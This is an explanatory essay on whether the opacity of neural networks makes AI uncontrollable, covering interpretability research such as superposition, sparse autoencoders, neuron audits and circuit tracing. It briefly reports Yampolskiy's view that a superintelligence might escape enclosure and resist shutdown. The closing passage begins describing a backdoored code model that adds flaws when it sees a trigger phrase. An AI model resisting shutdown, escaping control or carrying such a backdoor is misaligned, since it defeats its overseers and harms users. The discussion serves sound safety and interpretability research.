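# Whether the Opacity of AI Systems Means They Cannot Be Explained or Controlled

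## The argument from opacity, step by step

Most AI systems in wide use today are artificial neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A neural network is a program made of very many simple, connected arithmetic units. A training procedure adjusts the network's numbers until its outputs are good enough. Engineers do not write the rules that turn a question into an answer, and even after training nobody can say in full why a particular input led to a particular output. Philosophers call this opacity, and the press usually calls it the black box problem. More exactly, a system is opaque to a person who cannot follow or make sense of its workings, for whatever reason.

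Some writers go from the opacity of AI systems to a much larger claim, that nobody can control them. They often get there in a sentence or two. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, collects statements of this kind. One of the writers he quotes says that people would not understand superintelligences (hypothetical systems smarter than any person), and adds: "We therefore could not control them." With the missing steps filled in, the argument from opacity runs like this:

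1. Nobody can explain today's AI systems.
2. What is opaque in AI systems now will remain opaque (the permanence premise).
3. Nobody can predict a system that nobody can explain.
4. Nobody can control a system that nobody can predict.

So nobody can control AI systems.

The conclusion has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that nobody controls AI systems reliably yet. It does not need the permanence premise, and enough research progress would make it false. The strong version is that nobody ever will. It needs the permanence premise, and it needs premises 3 and 4 to hold for every future system and method, not just those so far. People easily shift between the two versions, partly because of the word "impossible". Yampolskiy quotes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that the word can mean either that something has been mathematically proved impossible from stated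 axioms or merely "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky said that all his own uses of it were in the second sense.

According to premises 3 and 4, control requires prediction, and prediction requires explanation. A single system that people can control but not explain would therefore show that at least one of these premises is false as stated. The conclusion also does not follow if "predict" means different things in the two premises, even if each premise is true on its own. Whether the argument works therefore depends partly on the definitions below.

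### How a number can be visible and its meaning hidden

A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, computes a single number from its inputs. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result, a, is the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay the same, but the activations change with every new input.

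Suppose a small network scores loan applications. One of its neurons receives an applicant's income (3, in tens of thousands), debts (2, in the same unit) and years at the current address (4). Its weights are 0.8, −1.1 and 0.1, and its constant is −0.3, so its activation is 2.4 − 2.2 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.3. This arithmetic is easy to check by hand, but it doesn't show what the 0.3 represents. Here one might guess "income roughly covers debts". However, each neuron in the next layer takes hundreds of activations like this one as inputs, and the layer after that takes theirs. After ten layers, there is little basis for a guess.

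Nor is there a designer to ask. Training starts from random weights. The procedure feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (a quantity called the loss, L), works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight a little in the helpful direction:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The procedure repeats this step over a huge number of examples. No one decides at any point what any neuron should represent.

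A language model works by the same arithmetic, turning text into numbers and computing a probability for each possible next fragment of text. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) says that leading models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters (weights and constants), and that even full access to them may not reveal what caused a specific output. Reading a hundred billion parameters at one per second would take more than three thousand years.

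Besides their size, AI systems are hard to understand because we lack the concepts to describe what happens inside them. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, repeats the physicist Steven Weinberg's observation that if a computer tracked every molecule in a glass of water and printed the results, nobody could find temperature or turbulence in the printout without already having those concepts. Putting the numbers in a more readable format does not help much. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that any neural network can in principle be converted into an enormous decision tree of "if" statements, which a person could read and still not understand. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a trained model's behaviour from its internal workings, is largely a search for the missing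 concepts.

### Opacity, and to whom

Not all opacity comes from neural networks. In 2016 Jenna Burrell separated three sources of it, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) lists as scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy. Secrecy keeps outsiders from examining a system that its owner may understand well. Technical illiteracy means lacking the training to read what a specialist could read. Scale and complexity limit specialists too. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that someone who could understand a machine in principle may find it infeasible to examine all of it, because it has so many connections and weights.

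Much of the opacity that people meet in practice is secrecy. Ignacio Cofone's law paper *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* describes nH Predict, a program that a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth used to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after the acute stage of an illness. The company resisted disclosure for years, until a federal court in Minnesota ordered it in March 2026 to produce internal documents. A US Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for this care more than doubled after the program went live. According to the lawsuit, about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. That is not the program's overall error rate, because fewer than one patient in five hundred appealed, and people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. The reversal rate is still alarming, and both it and the rise in denials could be found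 without inspecting the program's weights.

Even opacity that comes from complexity can be optional. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, observe that the organisation that picks the algorithm controls the degree of technical opacity, and that opaque models often perform only slightly better than explainable ones. This is a good reply to a lender or an insurer that blames complexity for its system's opacity. It applies poorly to large language models, which have no transparent substitute of similar ability.

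The argument from opacity is about opacity that comes from scale and complexity, and its strong version requires that nobody could ever remove it. The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a knower, X, at a given time if X does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether its result is justified. The opacity is essential if X could never know them all, "given the nature of X".

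The word "all" makes this a demanding standard. Humphreys says that most simulations are so fast and complex that no human or group of humans could in practice reproduce or understand the process. By that standard a weather forecast is also essentially opaque, yet meteorologists know a great deal about their models. Showing that no human can follow every step inside a language model does not by itself show that no human can explain the parts that matter.

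The definition is also relative to a knower. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, stresses the phrase "given the nature of X". On his reading, opacity is essential to the extent that a knower has no realistic means of getting past some real-world constraint, so it can stop being essential when new means become available. Humphreys allows for this when he discusses models that scientists can only work through numerically, step by step. He writes that if mathematicians found exact solutions for such a model, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear.

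The permanence premise is therefore harder to establish than it may look. It requires essential opacity, meaning opacity that no human could ever remove with any tools or theories. *Brokerage in the Black Box* asserts something close to this, calling opacity "a structural and enduring property rather than a transient technical shortcoming". Its reasons are the size of the models, their non-linear mathematics and the dense interactions between their layers. These are good reasons why today's researchers, with today's tools, find the models opaque. Showing that the opacity is enduring also requires an argument that no future theory could summarise what the numbers do. Yampolskiy's impossibility proofs for superintelligent systems are an attempt to provide one.

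### Three things an explanation might be

Suppose the loan network turns someone down and the applicant asks why. The applicant might want to know which input mattered. The bank can often find this out by experiment, for example by changing only the recorded income and running the network again. Or the applicant might be asking about the mechanism, meaning which neurons, connected in what way, turned those inputs into a refusal. Or the question might be about what in the training data and procedure led to that mechanism instead of another.

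Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, gives an example in which the three kinds of explanation differ. A credit model could learn to score borrowers by the quality of their clothing, because clothing correlates with income. The input that mattered would be clothing. The mechanism would be whatever set of connected neurons converts clothes into a score, which possibly nobody has traced. The explanation from training is that better-dressed people in the data tended to be better credit risks. Kroll thinks a critical review should reject this model, since nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and a reviewer could reach that verdict from the input alone.

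Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates the opacity of what a network has learned from the opacity of the learning process. It connects the opacity of the learning process to sensitive dependence on initial conditions, in which a small difference at the start of a process can produce a large one later. A researcher might therefore fully understand a mechanism and still be unable to explain why training produced it.

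Whether premise 1 is true also depends on how good an explanation has to be. Yampolskiy calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. By this standard, premise 1 is true of every large model. It is probably true of most human decisions as well, and Yampolskiy says that most people cannot explain how they recognise a face. Cofone uses a looser standard, on which engineers who cannot say exactly why an output occurred can still describe the data, the error rates and the tests. If that counts as partial explanation, premise 1 is false as stated, and its defender has to say which explanations are missing and why prediction depends on them.

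### Prediction and control

"Prediction" can mean foreseeing a system's exact output, the range of its outputs, or how often it fails. The range of the loan network's outputs may be known before training, if the last step of the calculation can only return a number between 0 and 1. The bank can estimate the failure rate from a sample of past loans whose outcomes it knows, but the estimate holds for future applicants only as far as they resemble the sample. Neither prediction requires any understanding of what the neurons represent. Someone can predict the exact output by running a copy of the network on the same input, but only if they know the input in advance.

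In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims that no one can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a system smarter than humans, even knowing its goals. He adds that this does not rule out statistical prediction that beats chance. He notes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which move it would make each turn, but they could predict that it would try to win.

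The meaning of "predict" is most likely to shift at this step. If it means foreseeing exact outputs, premise 3 is fairly plausible for a system that meets unfamiliar situations. But premise 4 would then mean that control requires foreseeing exact outputs, which is hard to believe, since managers supervise employees without knowing what sentences they will write tomorrow. If "predict" means knowing the range of outputs or the failure rate, premise 4 is much more reasonable, but premise 3 is doubtful because people measure the failure rates of unexplained systems all the time. The argument works only if both premises are true under the same meaning of the word.

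Control is the ability to reliably direct, limit, correct or stop a system. Directing a system means getting it to do what one wants. Limiting it means preventing it from taking some actions, for instance by giving a program no access to a bank's payment system. Correcting it means changing its behaviour after a fault appears. A person can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a train passenger can pull the emergency brake but cannot drive the train.

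Yampolskiy illustrates different degrees of directing an AI with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it has judged that a workout would do them good. With each type of control, the car relies more on its own interpretation and less on the passenger's words. Elsewhere in the paper, Yampolskiy discusses limiting and stopping an AI, arguing that a superintelligence might escape any enclosure and might resist being switched off.

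The case for needing an explanation is most intuitive when a system has to be corrected. American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) warns that nobody can repair a malfunctioning technology that they do not understand. This argument goes directly from explanation to control, without the step about prediction. It is right about repairs that depend on finding the faulty part, as a mechanic's do. Developers of neural networks can also train the model further on examples of the right behaviour. They can do this without locating the fault, but they then have to test whether it is gone or has only become rarer.

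How reliable control needs to be depends on how much harm a failure could do. Yampolskiy grants that some types of control are likely to be possible in some situations, and he calls a simple tic-tac-toe program fully controllable. But he argues that nobody can *fully* control advanced AI, and he won't accept less because the stakes are so high. Where existential impacts are possible, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety." Someone who thinks a failure would usually be survivable can accept everything he says about full control and still reject his conclusion that partial control is not enough.

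### A double pendulum and a ridden horse

A double pendulum is a rod that swings from a fixed pivot, with a second rod hinged to its free end. Newton's laws explain it about as well as anything has ever been explained. They give the acceleration of each rod from the current angles and speeds, and a computer can work out the motion from there in small steps. But when the swings are large, a tiny error in the starting position, δ₀, grows roughly exponentially:

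δ(t) ≈ δ₀ · e^(λt)

The number λ sets the pace. If Δ is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, the forecast lasts for about

t* ≈ (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀)

Suppose the error grows tenfold every second, and someone has measured the starting angle to a millionth of a radian. After six seconds the error is one radian and the forecast is useless. An instrument a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by three seconds.

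So a complete explanation does not guarantee exact prediction. This does not refute premise 3, which is about systems that nobody can explain. But it affects what we should expect from interpretability, because even a full account of a language model's mechanism might not let anyone predict its behaviour at the end of a long task.

Premise 4 is weaker. The range of the pendulum's motion is easy to predict, since the tip can never be further from the pivot than the combined length of the two rods, and a person can stop it by hand at any time. Engineers can also balance a double pendulum upright on a motorised cart. The controller measures the angles many times a second and moves the cart slightly to cancel each lean before it grows. This requires predicting only the next few hundredths of a second, as long as the correction comes quickly. However, the engineers rely on the equations of motion,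 so the example shows that control is possible without long-range prediction, but not that it is possible without explanation.

People rode horses for thousands of years without knowing how a horse's brain turns a pull on the rein into a change of direction, and nobody could fully explain it today. Riders still steer their horses, fence them in, train them out of bad habits and bring them to a halt. They cannot predict every step, but they know roughly what a given horse will and won't do, and what tends to frighten it. Horses occasionally bolt, but riders' control was reliable enough for armies and postal services. People also manage one another without fully understanding how each other's minds work. An essay on the blog Crooked Timber says that human minds are often opaque to each other in Humphreys's sense, and Kroll makes a similar point about human decisions.

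The horse is a counterexample to the claim that control always requires explanation. An obvious objection to applying it to AI is that riders had many generations of tame, similar animals to learn from, and that a horse does not plan against its rider. Yampolskiy quotes a remark that humans control tigers by being smarter, not stronger. A defender of the argument could therefore claim only that nobody can control an unexplained system that is more capable than the people in charge of it. The horse is not a counterexample to this narrower claim, but the claim no longer covers every neural network, and it excludes the loan network. It also depends mainly on the system's superior ability, with opacity making the problem worse, so it needs its own defence.

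### Who accepts which premise

Yampolskiy, the best-known defender of the strong conclusion, does not argue for it from opacity. He treats unexplainability and unpredictability as separate results with separate arguments, and *Unpredictability of AI* says that they are related but not the same. His case for uncontrollability would be no weaker if premise 3 failed, so refuting the argument from opacity does not refute him.

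Kroll objects to dismissing harmful systems as "fundamentally inscrutable and therefore uncontrollable", and would call the use of inadequate technology malpractice by whoever runs it. He concedes that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally hard to understand. He was writing in 2018, mostly about software built for a definite purpose, such as credit scoring. His position is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, which has no single purpose to check it against.

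| | 1. Nobody can explain today's AI | 2. It will remain opaque | 3. No prediction without explanation | 4. No control without prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Accepts for deep neural networks; rejects for simple narrow programs | Accepts for some decisions of superintelligent systems | Does not rely on it; argues for unpredictability separately | Accepts for full control, with unpredictability as one ground among several |
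| Kroll | Rejects; grants that learned mechanisms are hard to understand | Rejects; no system is inscrutable of necessity | Rejects; testing and validation matter more than mechanism | Rejects; medicine has enforceable standards without perfect foresight |
| Cofone | Accepts for full causal explanations of some systems; partial ones remain possible | Rejects as a general claim about complex technology | Rejects in effect; error rates do not require the mathematics | Rejects in effect; treats opacity as a problem that governance can solve |

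## How much of a neural network can now be explained

Researchers have explained at least one neural network almost completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113 and worked out how it did so. In this arithmetic, numbers return to 0 after 112, like hours starting over on a clock, so 60 + 70 equals 17 (130 minus 113). The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but it had only one layer. Its training data contained sums and their answers, with no instructions on how to add.

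*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the network treats numbers as rotations. In the simplest version, the number *a* stands for a turn of *a*/113 of a full circle, so 60 is a turn of 191.15 degrees and 70 is a turn of 223.01 degrees. Together they make 414.16 degrees, which points the same way as 54.16 degrees, the turn for 17. Going past the full circle subtracts the 113, so no separate step is needed.

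A network can only do arithmetic, so it represents each turn by its cosine and sine and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

For 60 and 70, the first identity gives about 0.7174 − 0.1319 = 0.5855, which is the cosine of 54.16 degrees. The network then scores every possible answer c from 0 to 112. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) gives the score as

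cos(ω(a + b − c))

where ω is the angle of one step round the circle. When c is 17, a + b − c is 113, which is a whole number of turns, so the score is 1, the highest value a cosine can have. With this step size the wrong answer 18 scores 0.998, which is uncomfortably close. The network adds up the scores for several step sizes, and this pulls the answers apart. If a step is thirty times as large, for example, 17 still scores 1 but 18 scores about −0.10.

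The explanation also cleared up an oddity in the training. The network soon got every training sum right but kept failing on new ones until, much later, its accuracy on them suddenly rose. Researchers call such a late jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured the network's error after deleting the step sizes their explanation did not need, and again after deleting the ones it did. They found that the circular method had been forming gradually before the jump. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as one from rote memorisation to a general principle.

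*A Toy Model of Universality* replicated the result for addition modulo 113. But networks trained on this task don't all learn the same method. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes a "Clock" algorithm and a less familiar "Pizza" algorithm, and says that how training produces them has yet to be explained to a similarly high standard.

The addition network refutes the idea that neural networks are inexplicable by nature. It is much weaker evidence against premise 1, which concerns the AI systems that people use. Unlike a language model, the network performs one task with a known right answer, can be described with mathematics that already existed, and has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone can run them all and check.

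### Why larger networks looked unreadable

An obvious way to study a larger network is to see what makes each of its neurons respond. Researchers tried this on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network Google built in 2014. In 2020, a group including Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata described a neuron in it that responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts. A neuron like this, which seems to respond to unrelated things, is called polysemantic. Nobody can tell from its activation alone whether the picture shows a cat or a car.

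The leading explanation was superposition. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, and a network may have more useful features to represent than it has neurons. Superposition is the idea that it then stores each feature as a pattern across several neurons and lets the patterns overlap. Suppose a network has two neurons and three features: the text is in French, the text is about money, and the text is computer code. It can give each feature a direction in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

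French = (1, 0)

money = (−0.5, 0.87)

code = (−0.5, −0.87)

The two numbers in each pair are the activations of the first and second neurons. A later part of the network measures how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each neuron's current activation by the matching number in the feature's pair and adding the results. For a French text, the activations are (1, 0), so the French reading is 1 and the money and code readings are both −0.5, which is the overlap between any two of these features. The function from the previous section, which turns negative sums into zero, then removes the two wrong readings.

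A French text about money gives activations of (0.5, 0.87). The readings are then 0.5 for French, 0.5 for money and −1 for code. The −1 becomes zero, so the network gets the right features at half strength. If all three features are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. Someone who looks only at the first neuron will see −0.5 for both money and code, and will conclude that it mixes unrelated things.

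Real networks have thousands of neurons in a layer, which leaves room for a very large number of directions that overlap only slightly. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) wrote in *From superposition to sparse codes* that recent evidence suggested neural networks encode features in superposition. If they do, individual neurons are the wrong thing to study, and researchers have to recover the features first.

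### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that tries to recover them. It takes the activations of the original network, x, and turns them into a much longer list of numbers, h, one for each supposed feature. It then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (|h₁| + |h₂| + |h₃| + …)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version, so the first part measures how much the autoencoder got wrong. The second part penalises it for using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the example with two neurons, a good sparse autoencoder would turn (1, 0) into a single active feature, the one for French. The researcher still has to work out that the feature means French, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

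In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer. A rater scored, out of 14, how well they could interpret the transformer's neurons and the features the autoencoders found. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12. These results made sparse autoencoders the main tool in the field for a while.

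Enthusiasm for mapping models' features had faded by 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same model reported different features. A feature labelled "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Using the features for practical tasks, such as detecting lies, generally worked no better than simpler methods.

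The formula's penalty on using many features makes the rebuilt activations less accurate, so some of what the network computes is always missing. Different sets of features can also give nearly the same total, and the formula doesn't determine which set the network really uses. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. These autoencoders scored similarly on common measures of quality to autoencoders for trained transformers. They may have been describing patterns in the text that passed through the network. A good score on those measures is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found something the network learned.

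Olah, who now leads interpretability research at Anthropic, had already raised the possibility that much of the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. That would be close to essential opacity. But the problems with sparse autoencoders are evidence for it only if superposition was the right diagnosis.

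### The cat-and-car neuron, read again

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a single thing, a V shape. He had helped to discover the neuron, and he now works at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability. He reached this conclusion by looking again at the same grid of images. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. A revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

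The V shape is a more convincing explanation than a common property anyone could suggest after seeing the pictures, because it also covers pool tables and trains, which "cats and cars" would not suggest, and correctly excludes round things. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this general kind, each detecting a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

He also reinterprets the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. The network seemed to spread a car feature across a set of unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. When he re-examined the circuit, he found that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. To his knowledge, nobody has published another candidate for a circuit that spreads out a feature and later recovers it.

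The retrained versions of InceptionV1 are better evidence than the reinterpretation of one neuron. When researchers first studied the network, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret. When he retrains the original architecture, the deep layers are still messy, which suggests that the architecture caused the problem.

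He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition implies that a smaller network should pack more unrelated things into each neuron. He reports that this does not happen. Instead, a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. This is a real test of the theory, although he relied on his own judgment and tools to decide what counted as easy to interpret, and an image classifier is much simpler than a language model.

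Cammarata proposes that most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to new patterns related to those it already detects as training continues. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who watched the neuron develop would see a connection at each step, but someone who saw only the finished neuron would find none between the first pattern and the last. Another neuron, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes as an example on his blog thezvi, fired on "pr", on strings of encoded web addresses and on some Bengali. When decoded, the addresses contained "pr" words.

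Cammarata writes that polysemanticity is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron". If he is right, much of this opacity came from the observers, which fits the definition of opacity as relative to a knower and counts against the premise that opacity is permanent. For years, specialists had the evidence they needed to understand the cat-and-car neuron, but they treated it as a standard example of something unreadable because they lacked a fairly simple concept.

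### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's most quoted figures come from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba. In such models, a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations can have different effects, so Cammarata counts each end separately and calls it a pole. From preliminary audits, he and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He says they found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

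Mowshowitz points out that the 90% measures something different from the figure of about 1.7% that people have compared it with. The lower figure comes from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, which studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model. A language model wrote an explanation of each neuron, and the project tested how well another model could predict the neuron's activations from that explanation. About 1.7% of neurons passed on the project's most generous measure. The Qwen3-32B audit measures how many jobs a pole has. A neuron with a single job would have failed the 2023 test if its automatic explanation was bad.

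Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. So most of the rise from 1.7% comes from the new method, not from newer models being easier to interpret. The method combines better tools with a different standard for success, and these figures don't show how much each contributed. Scoring the new descriptions with the 2023 test would help to separate the two effects.

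Cammarata says that the share of neurons with one job depends on what one counts as "one thing" and on how many weak activations one includes. For example, one neuron activates strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and steam engines, so it could be counted as having one job or three. He warns against treating the percentage as precise, and says he kept a rough number in the essay because early reviewers felt unanchored without one.

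He also calls the essay a working hypothesis. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it gains if people believe that networks are interpretable. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* gives the company's valuation as $1.25 billion in February 2026. Some of the most enthusiastic reactions came from people at OpenAI, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. But Cammarata is also contradicting work that made his reputation. Given both facts, it is best to look at what other people find.

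### The dispute

Neel Nanda, who led the work on the addition network and now leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This is a fair criticism of the 90% figure, because an auditor who may describe a neuron's job as broadly as they like can find a single job for almost any neuron.

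Chris Potts of Stanford University was harsher. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, says he considered the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. "Hunch" seems too dismissive of the retrained image networks, which anyone can browse. It was more reasonable for the claims about language models, because in October Goodfire had published little of the evidence for them.

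Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of explaining neural networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Such a percentage is hard to measure, so his figure is best taken as an expert's impression. It does not contradict the 90%, because Cammarata was counting neurons whose main job someone can describe, while Hilton was talking about how the whole network works. Researchers could know what nearly every neuron does and still not know how the neurons together produce the network's output.

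According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far. He said that the news was not a full solution and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. He thus conceded much of what Hilton and Nanda wanted, leaving the narrower question of whether the descriptions of single neurons are any good.

### Later tests of the neuron descriptions

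A description is too loose if it fits whatever the neuron does. One can test for this by asking someone who has only the description to predict the neuron's behaviour. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used this test. It is the essay's companion paper, which Cammarata co-wrote and Goodfire published on 10 November. In the study, AI agents experimented on neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote short descriptions of them.

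A judge model given a description of a neuron could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Agents could use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens (fragments of text). In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's output, and then replaced the neuron's activations with ones simulated from the description alone. Where the neuron's activations were strong, the simulated ones repaired 73% of the damage that a substitute could have repaired.

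These results answer much of the complaint that the descriptions are too loose, because a description that fitted anything would be useless for prediction. But the 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage, then in ordinary text the judge would wrongly flag about fifty passages for every one it flagged correctly.

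The researchers also removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, and the language-model loss rose by only 2.9%. A researcher who focuses on strong activations is therefore looking at most of what drives the model's ordinary performance. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts.

The most useful outside evidence so far comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on prompts about a password-cracking tool called John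 the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs suggest that it mixes unrelated topics, but it has the same simple effect in both cases, which is to add the word "John".

Shone and Dunlap's result supports the general idea that neurons are more readable than researchers had thought, but it does not replicate the Qwen3-32B audit, because they asked a different question. Their 1% and Cammarata's 2–4% measure different failures, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

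| Work | Model | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI project, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons whose automatic explanation passed the most generous measure | About 1.7% |
| Cammarata's re-examination, as told by Hindustan Times | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | Roughly 90% |
| Shone and Dunlap | Open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Sampled cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

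### From neurons to whole computations

Researchers can know what a model's neurons do without knowing how the model reaches an answer, just as a complete wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system does not by itself explain how the worm behaves. To explain an answer, they need to identify circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. One circuit explained nearly all of the addition network's behavior. A language model probably contains an enormous number of circuits, and different prompts use different ones.

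In March 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team published a method called circuit tracing. The team trained a stand-in for parts of the model, built from features much like those of a sparse autoencoder, then graphed which features raised or lowered which others as the model answered a given prompt. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas combining with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To check this, the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

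Without that check, the explanation would only be a plausible story. Emmanuel Ameisen, a member of the team, says in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that the researchers guess what a part of the model does, turn that part off, and see whether the model stops doing it. He compares this to working out how a mouse works. The approach has led to some surprising findings, including that models often settle on words well before they write them.

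But the method often fails. The team said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only part of the mechanism, and because they describe the stand-in, they may not match what the model itself does. The prompts were also short. A model that writes a long program runs through its layers again for every token, so the number of steps to explain grows very quickly.

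The stand-in may not be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a method for tracing circuits directly through a model's neurons. They found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, which means roughly that a circuit needs no more neurons than it would features. Their paper first appeared in January, nine months before Cammarata's essay, so the return to neurons does not rest on Goodfire's work alone. A neuron circuit also has the advantage that its parts certainly exist in the model.

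Shone and Dunlap studied such circuits for facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow what was going on. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to know how a model recalled a fact, but less so for anyone who wants to be sure of finding every route by which it could. Computer scientists have also shown that some searches for circuits are intractable in the worst case.

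Premise 1 is therefore already false on a loose standard. Researchers can explain what many neurons do and how a model answers some short questions, and they can test both kinds of explanation by experiment. Still, nobody can explain a large language model as completely as Nanda and colleagues explained the addition network. For most practical purposes nobody needs to, unless they want to show that a model will never do a certain thing.

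### Ruling out a hidden behaviour

Suppose someone has trained a language model to write secure code, but to add a flaw when the prompt contains a particular phrase. An auditor who does not know the phrase wants to find out whether the model has any behaviour like this.

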